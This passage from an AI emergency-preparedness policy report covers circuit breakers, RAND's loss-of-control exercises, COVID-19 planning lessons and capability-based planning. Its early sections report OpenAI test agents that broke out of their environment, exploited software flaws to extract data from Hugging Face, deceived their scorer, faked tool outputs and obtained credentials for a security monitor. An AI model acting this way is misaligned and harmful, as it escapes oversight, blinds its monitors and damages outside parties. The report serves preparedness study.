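| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the test. | Containment begins |
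| By 21 July | OpenAI briefs the Trump administration, then goes public. | Notice to government |
| 25–29 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model, then finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. | Containment continues |

Late notice was the bigger problem. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of its teams had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board or its importance when they handled the July outage. An emergency plan is meant to prevent such failures of escalation. The account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the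 company's safeguards and response.

Within hours of one agent finding a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it, according to Greenblatt. An official who learned of the attack a day later would have been too late to prevent it. Hugging Face's staff ended it two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Two House subcommittee leaders, one from each party, later pointed out in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) that safety guardrails can stop defenders from using AI models for forensic work. An emergency plan could therefore also arrange in advance for trusted defenders to get access to capable models.

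A 24-hour reporting rule might not have made a difference. OpenAI says it connected its models to the attack on 20 July and made this public the next day, which would roughly have met Ortega's deadline. But two people told Reuters that the company realised on 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The rule would have helped only if the 27 June alert had counted as an incident. It might not have, because the model behind most of the activity was never meant for release and would have had no national security case. A California official confirmed in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 either, according to Mission Local.

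The incident is also a warning about relying on patches, because fixing software was not enough while the agents looking for new flaws were still running. In early July, OpenAI responded much as a CERT would, by fixing the flaws and telling the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again. The following night, one got out through another, previously unknown flaw.

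A coordinating team with reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI might still have shortened the delay, provided that OpenAI had reported the trouble of early July. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an unknown agent while OpenAI was cleaning up after its own agents, and neither knew it was the same incident. They worked this out on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

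### Stopping without waiting

A circuit breaker is a pre-installed mechanism that stops a process automatically when humans would be too slow. For example, when a reactor's instrument readings pass set limits, its protection system inserts control rods that halt the chain reaction. US stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close.

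Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, where the danger comes from how systems interact and ends once someone breaks the connection. These breakers range from a kill switch inside one company to shutdowns across several countries. An adversarial AI system would adapt to a fixed stop, so for that case Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, which officials would relax only after removing the threat. Circuit breakers need less political agreement than these measures, and companies could install the simpler ones now.

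The Hugging Face agents don't fit fully into either category. Nobody had told them to coordinate, but they worked around controls deliberately. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. A simple breaker could probably have stopped many of them. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, the company was testing with hindsight, and a breaker depends on the information it receives. Agents had faked the output of a tool in more than 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, though the fakes they saw were easy to spot. The breaker also has to be somewhere the agents cannot reach, because they obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks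 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Some stops will always need human judgement, and a plan can delegate authority for those in advance, as nuclear plants do with the staff who declare emergencies. Authority alone would not have been enough on 27 June, when the on-call staff considered whether to stop the test and let it continue. A trigger would have helped more, such as a company rule that any test must stop when an agent breaks out of its assigned environment and can restart only with a senior manager's approval.

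Whether to stop a system depends on the probability *p* that the alarm is real, the harm *H* if nobody acts, and the cost *C* of a mistaken shutdown. If stopping prevents all the harm, it is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented, *pH*, is greater than the expected cost of a mistaken shutdown, (1 − *p*)*C*. This is true when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If interrupting a company's test costs $1 million and could prevent $100 million of harm, stopping makes sense when the chance that the alarm is real is above about 1%. For a national network shutdown that costs $10 billion and could prevent $100 billion of harm, the threshold is about 9%.

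These numbers are invented, but they show why an automatic stop is easy to justify inside a laboratory and much harder for a country's networks. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could bring down supply chains, and that losing power could cut off life-support equipment. Backup systems reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown, so they make leaders more willing to order one when it is necessary.

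### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND has rehearsed decisions on that scale in four two-hour exercises, held from spring 2025 and described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the President's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last exercise was limited to current and former officials.

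The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's digital systems, and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

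All four groups struggled with attribution because the right response depended on it. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent was acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks, which they could hardly seek while also acting against China. The Hugging Face incident raised a milder version of this problem, since the victim could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

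Players also struggled with how to shut systems down. They wanted to disconnect the most dangerous systems and keep the rest running, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. It would need the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign, and some players thought that off switches would have to be physical in case the software was compromised. Players had no plan to follow, and in one exercise they pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate a response. Their ideas for countering the agents ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

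The scenario withheld the attacker's identity and then revealed an extreme threat, so it was bound to make attribution and shutdown difficult. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how a real crisis would unfold. Players identified some measures they would take whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. Officials could begin these before attribution, but only if they already knew which data centres to isolate and had the legal power to order it.

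## Preparing for an event without precedent: the lessons drawn from COVID-19

The triggers, powers and drills that planners propose for AI all come from earlier kinds of disaster, but an AI emergency may resemble none of them. COVID-19 gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Influenza and COVID-19 are both respiratory infections that pass from person to person. If a plan for influenza did not fit COVID-19, a plan adapted from those for reactor accidents and disease outbreaks seems even less likely to fit an AI system that has escaped control.

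### Why the British plan failed

This argument assumes that the plan failed because it was for the wrong disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) also concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment included scenarios in which an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and an "emerging infectious disease" killed 200. Officials had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, so nobody planned for a pandemic caused by a new virus other than influenza. Britain could trace the contacts of a few hundred patients but had no system it could expand to the whole population.

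Hallett rejects the excuse that such a virus was unforeseeable. SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already shown the danger, and in 2018 WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its research priorities.

The strategy, published in 2011 and never updated, had another fault that would have mattered in an influenza pandemic too. Planners assumed they could not stop the virus from spreading, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, Health Secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry this was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a document written before he took office, but Hallett also lists the neglect of prevention among the strategy's main flaws. The government virtually abandoned the strategy once the pandemic began.

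Britain's failure to act on the lessons of its pandemic rehearsals was a bigger problem than a lack of rehearsal. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The exercise produced 22 lessons and a warning that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The board in charge of that work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government diverted staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, thinks the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

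Officials had even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which simulated 50 cases of MERS eight months before Cygnus. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak, and listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing on South Korea's experience. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing. South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it to find and isolate COVID-19 cases early in 2020.

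Britain therefore had no mass testing or tracing because it had planned for the wrong scenario, but it was through neglect that nobody corrected the scenario or finished even the influenza work. South Korea's success also weakens the objection that countries cannot prepare for an event without precedent, because it prepared for a new disease by learning from an older one. However, those two diseases come from related viruses and the same laboratories can test for both, whereas a reactor accident and an AI system that evades control have much less in common.

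### The case for preparing in advance

Advocates of AI emergency planning conclude from COVID-19 that governments must settle powers, budgets and roles beforehand. Chatham House compares the pandemic with the WannaCry attack and with the financial crisis of 2007–08, where it credits the response to four conditions:

- symmetric harm: all major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once, so they had reason to cooperate;
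- existing institutional capacity: central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place;
- epistemic clarity: experts understood how the trouble spread and could agree on a diagnosis;
- concentrated authority: emergency powers let a few institutions act without the usual vetoes.

Chatham House judged that COVID-19 did not meet these conditions. WHO could not enforce anything, people disputed where the virus came from and whether to trust the experts, and countries competed for vaccines. National responses ranged from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's "zero-COVID" restrictions. The official death toll passed 7 million, while estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

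Three crises are too few to show that these conditions cause success. Chatham House also focuses mainly on whether a crisis leads to lasting international rules, which is different from whether governments contain it quickly. The list is still useful for identifying which conditions planners can control. They can build institutions, assign authority and improve monitoring before an emergency, but they can't ensure that the harm falls evenly. If one state stole model weights from a company in another, the first state would gain from the incident, and by Chatham House's reasoning the two states would be unlikely to cooperate.

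One of its proposals is to draft international agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes them politically possible. A US-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An AI agreement could fix the main obligations in advance and leave other parts interchangeable, to suit different kinds of crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post by a humanitarian-response worker, adds practical questions to settle early, such as who speaks to the public when false messages fill social media feeds and who keeps governments in contact if normal communications fail.

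Emergency plans may be harder to fund than to write. Neely (2026), in *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, doubts that an AI incident behaves like a pathogen but expects the same "funding psychology" to apply, since nobody gets promoted for a crisis that never happens. Joi (2026), in *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, reports an expert's warning that the world is already forgetting the pandemic's main lessons.

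### What sceptics conclude from the same pandemic

Some sceptics believe the pandemic showed that governments may not act even with plenty of warning. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) considered a "slow takeoff", in which powerful AI arrives gradually. Under the definition she used, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A gradual arrival should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious.

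Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

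Commenters on the post questioned the comparison. One argued that AI researchers are trying to keep dangerous systems from being deployed, whereas nobody can prevent every new virus. They added that institutions took about two months to respond to COVID-19 and would probably have years to respond to AI. Another thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because it arrived suddenly, whereas people would see AI gradually improving around them. Krakovna agreed that the match was imperfect. In a later review of her post, she noted that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could improve institutions.

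These replies are more reassuring about long-term policy than about emergencies. Two months would be far too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents adopted a new method within hours. Krakovna's point about consensus is also a good argument for triggers, because a trigger requires someone to act before everyone agrees.

Critics also say that governments overreached and lost the public's trust. Britain's 2011 strategy relied on voluntary compliance and kept legal coercion as a last resort. In March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that this measure was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it. The lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and no official risk assessment had covered its side effects. Chatham House adds that low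 trust led people in many countries to resist emergency measures.

Hallett's evidence shows that ministers imposed the lockdown without having weighed it beforehand. It does not settle whether they were wrong to impose it, which she leaves to later reports. She wants governments to decide in advance which coercive measures they might use, estimate the costs and benefits, and tell the public. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a lockdown would be shutting down networks or data centres.

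Chatham House proposes AI emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Ministers may find it easier to abuse a power that already exists, but COVID-19 suggests that they will create one anyway if the crisis is bad enough, and they are unlikely to write careful limits in the middle of it. Automatic activation seems better suited to powers to demand data than to powers to shut down networks, because many early alarms will be false.

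Some critics on the left object to preparedness itself. *Preventing pandemics or preparing for them* (Carrigan, 2021) summarises Richard Seymour's argument that governments prepare for disasters as if they were inevitable instead of changing the conditions that cause them. The critical theorist Fabio Vighi goes much further. According to Sublation Magazine's summary, he holds that lockdowns served to slow the economy so that central banks could rescue the financial system without runaway inflation.

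The British evidence supports Seymour much better than Vighi. Hancock, a Conservative minister, also complained that the strategy was for living with a disaster instead of preventing one. A government staging an emergency for financial reasons would presumably have prepared its finance ministry, but Hallett found that the Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. If Seymour's argument also applies to AI, companies might go on building dangerous systems while the public pays to prepare for the consequences. An emergency plan would deserve that criticism if it replaced safety rules, but would deserve it less if it required developers to report near misses and install ways to stop their systems.

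### Planning for functions instead of predictions

The main answer to the lack of precedent is capability-based planning, which means preparing functions that are useful in many possible crises instead of planning for the most likely one. US defence planners have long worked this way, and British health officials moved towards it after COVID-19. Sir Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about flexible capabilities. Even the preparations for a no-deal Brexit, which had delayed pandemic work, proved partly useful. According to the former minister Oliver Dowden, they left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could move to the pandemic response.

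For AI, Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Nobody knows how likely this is, but officials can still work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers they would need to stop it.

The researchers, a team of five at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tested the method in a pilot published in August 2026. They began with four classes of threat: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, giving eight combinations, and looked for published scenarios to fit them. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. The final library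 had 28 or 29 scenarios; the paper gives both figures.

This procedure is meant to expose the planners' biases. An earlier US exercise drew up a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned heavily towards terrorism.

The team then defined 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing (the action) a deployed AI system (the target). For every scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

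- Applicable (*A*): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (*D*): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (*N*): would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

Effectiveness (*E*), harmful side effects (*X*) and the severity of each scenario (*S*) are scored from 1 to 3, where a severity of 3 means a threat to humanity's existence. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on its priorities.

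| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies and helps at least partly, without severe side effects | *A* = yes, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute | *N* = yes, *E* ≥ 2 |
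| Worst-case | It is load-bearing in an existential scenario | *N* = yes, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on coordination before agreeing on how likely each threat is or how much risk to accept. They suggest two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already work.

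Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems counted in 32%, the highest share. Coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one, so a government that prepared only to coordinate would still have the harder work to do.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. The researchers had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of those 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios needed few. Governments would also find it harder to improvise in a loss of control. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

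If a response needs 12 capabilities at once, small weaknesses in each can make the whole response unreliable. If, for example, each worked 90% of the time and failed independently of the others, all 12 would work together only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Perfecting one of them would raise this to just 31%. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

The pilot is too small to support strong conclusions. No capability had more than two ratings for any scenario. The researchers chose the scenarios themselves, and they also assigned the ratings instead of surveying a panel of experts. They say the rankings are tentative. Twelve is also the maximum for a single scenario, and they found about as much variation within each class of threat as between classes. The method does not weight scenarios by likelihood, so a class with more scenarios counts for more. The method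 shows what a government would need, but not what any particular government has or when it should act.

The lack of precedent also makes the rating stage difficult. Planners no longer have to predict which crisis will come, but they still have to judge whether containment would work against a kind of system nobody has faced. Mengesha and colleagues concede that such ratings are "informed guesses". The approach is much better at revealing that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown than at showing whether a shutdown would work.

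A better list of capabilities would not have cured the neglect that Hallett found without a commitment to build them. Britain already had 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging its design and ministers more closely involved in acting on the results.

### Sudden emergency or gradual risk

Whether officials do this work for AI depends partly on how their government classifies the risk. China includes AI security incidents in its national emergency plan. The plan covers unexpected events that cause or "may cause" serious social harm, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published "National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents"*, so officials need not wait for harm. It belongs to a four-tier response system, which *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (Gong, 2025) describes as covering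 natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security.

In September 2025, China issued more detailed guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and "content security breaches", according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Those examples are closer to the everyday problems of running an online service than to a loss of control over an AI system.

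In August 2026, Britain still classified AI as a chronic risk, one that weakens a country gradually, rather than an acute risk that could strike suddenly, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Its National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge extremely unlikely. The classification matters because calling a risk chronic does not prompt anyone to ask who would take charge on the first day of an emergency. But listing a risk does little to ensure that a country prepares well for it, as the influenza plan showed.

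The researchers consider the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the whole government could respond to crises, Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, used a "red team" to look for weaknesses. The Cabinet Office led the assessment, but no body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require.
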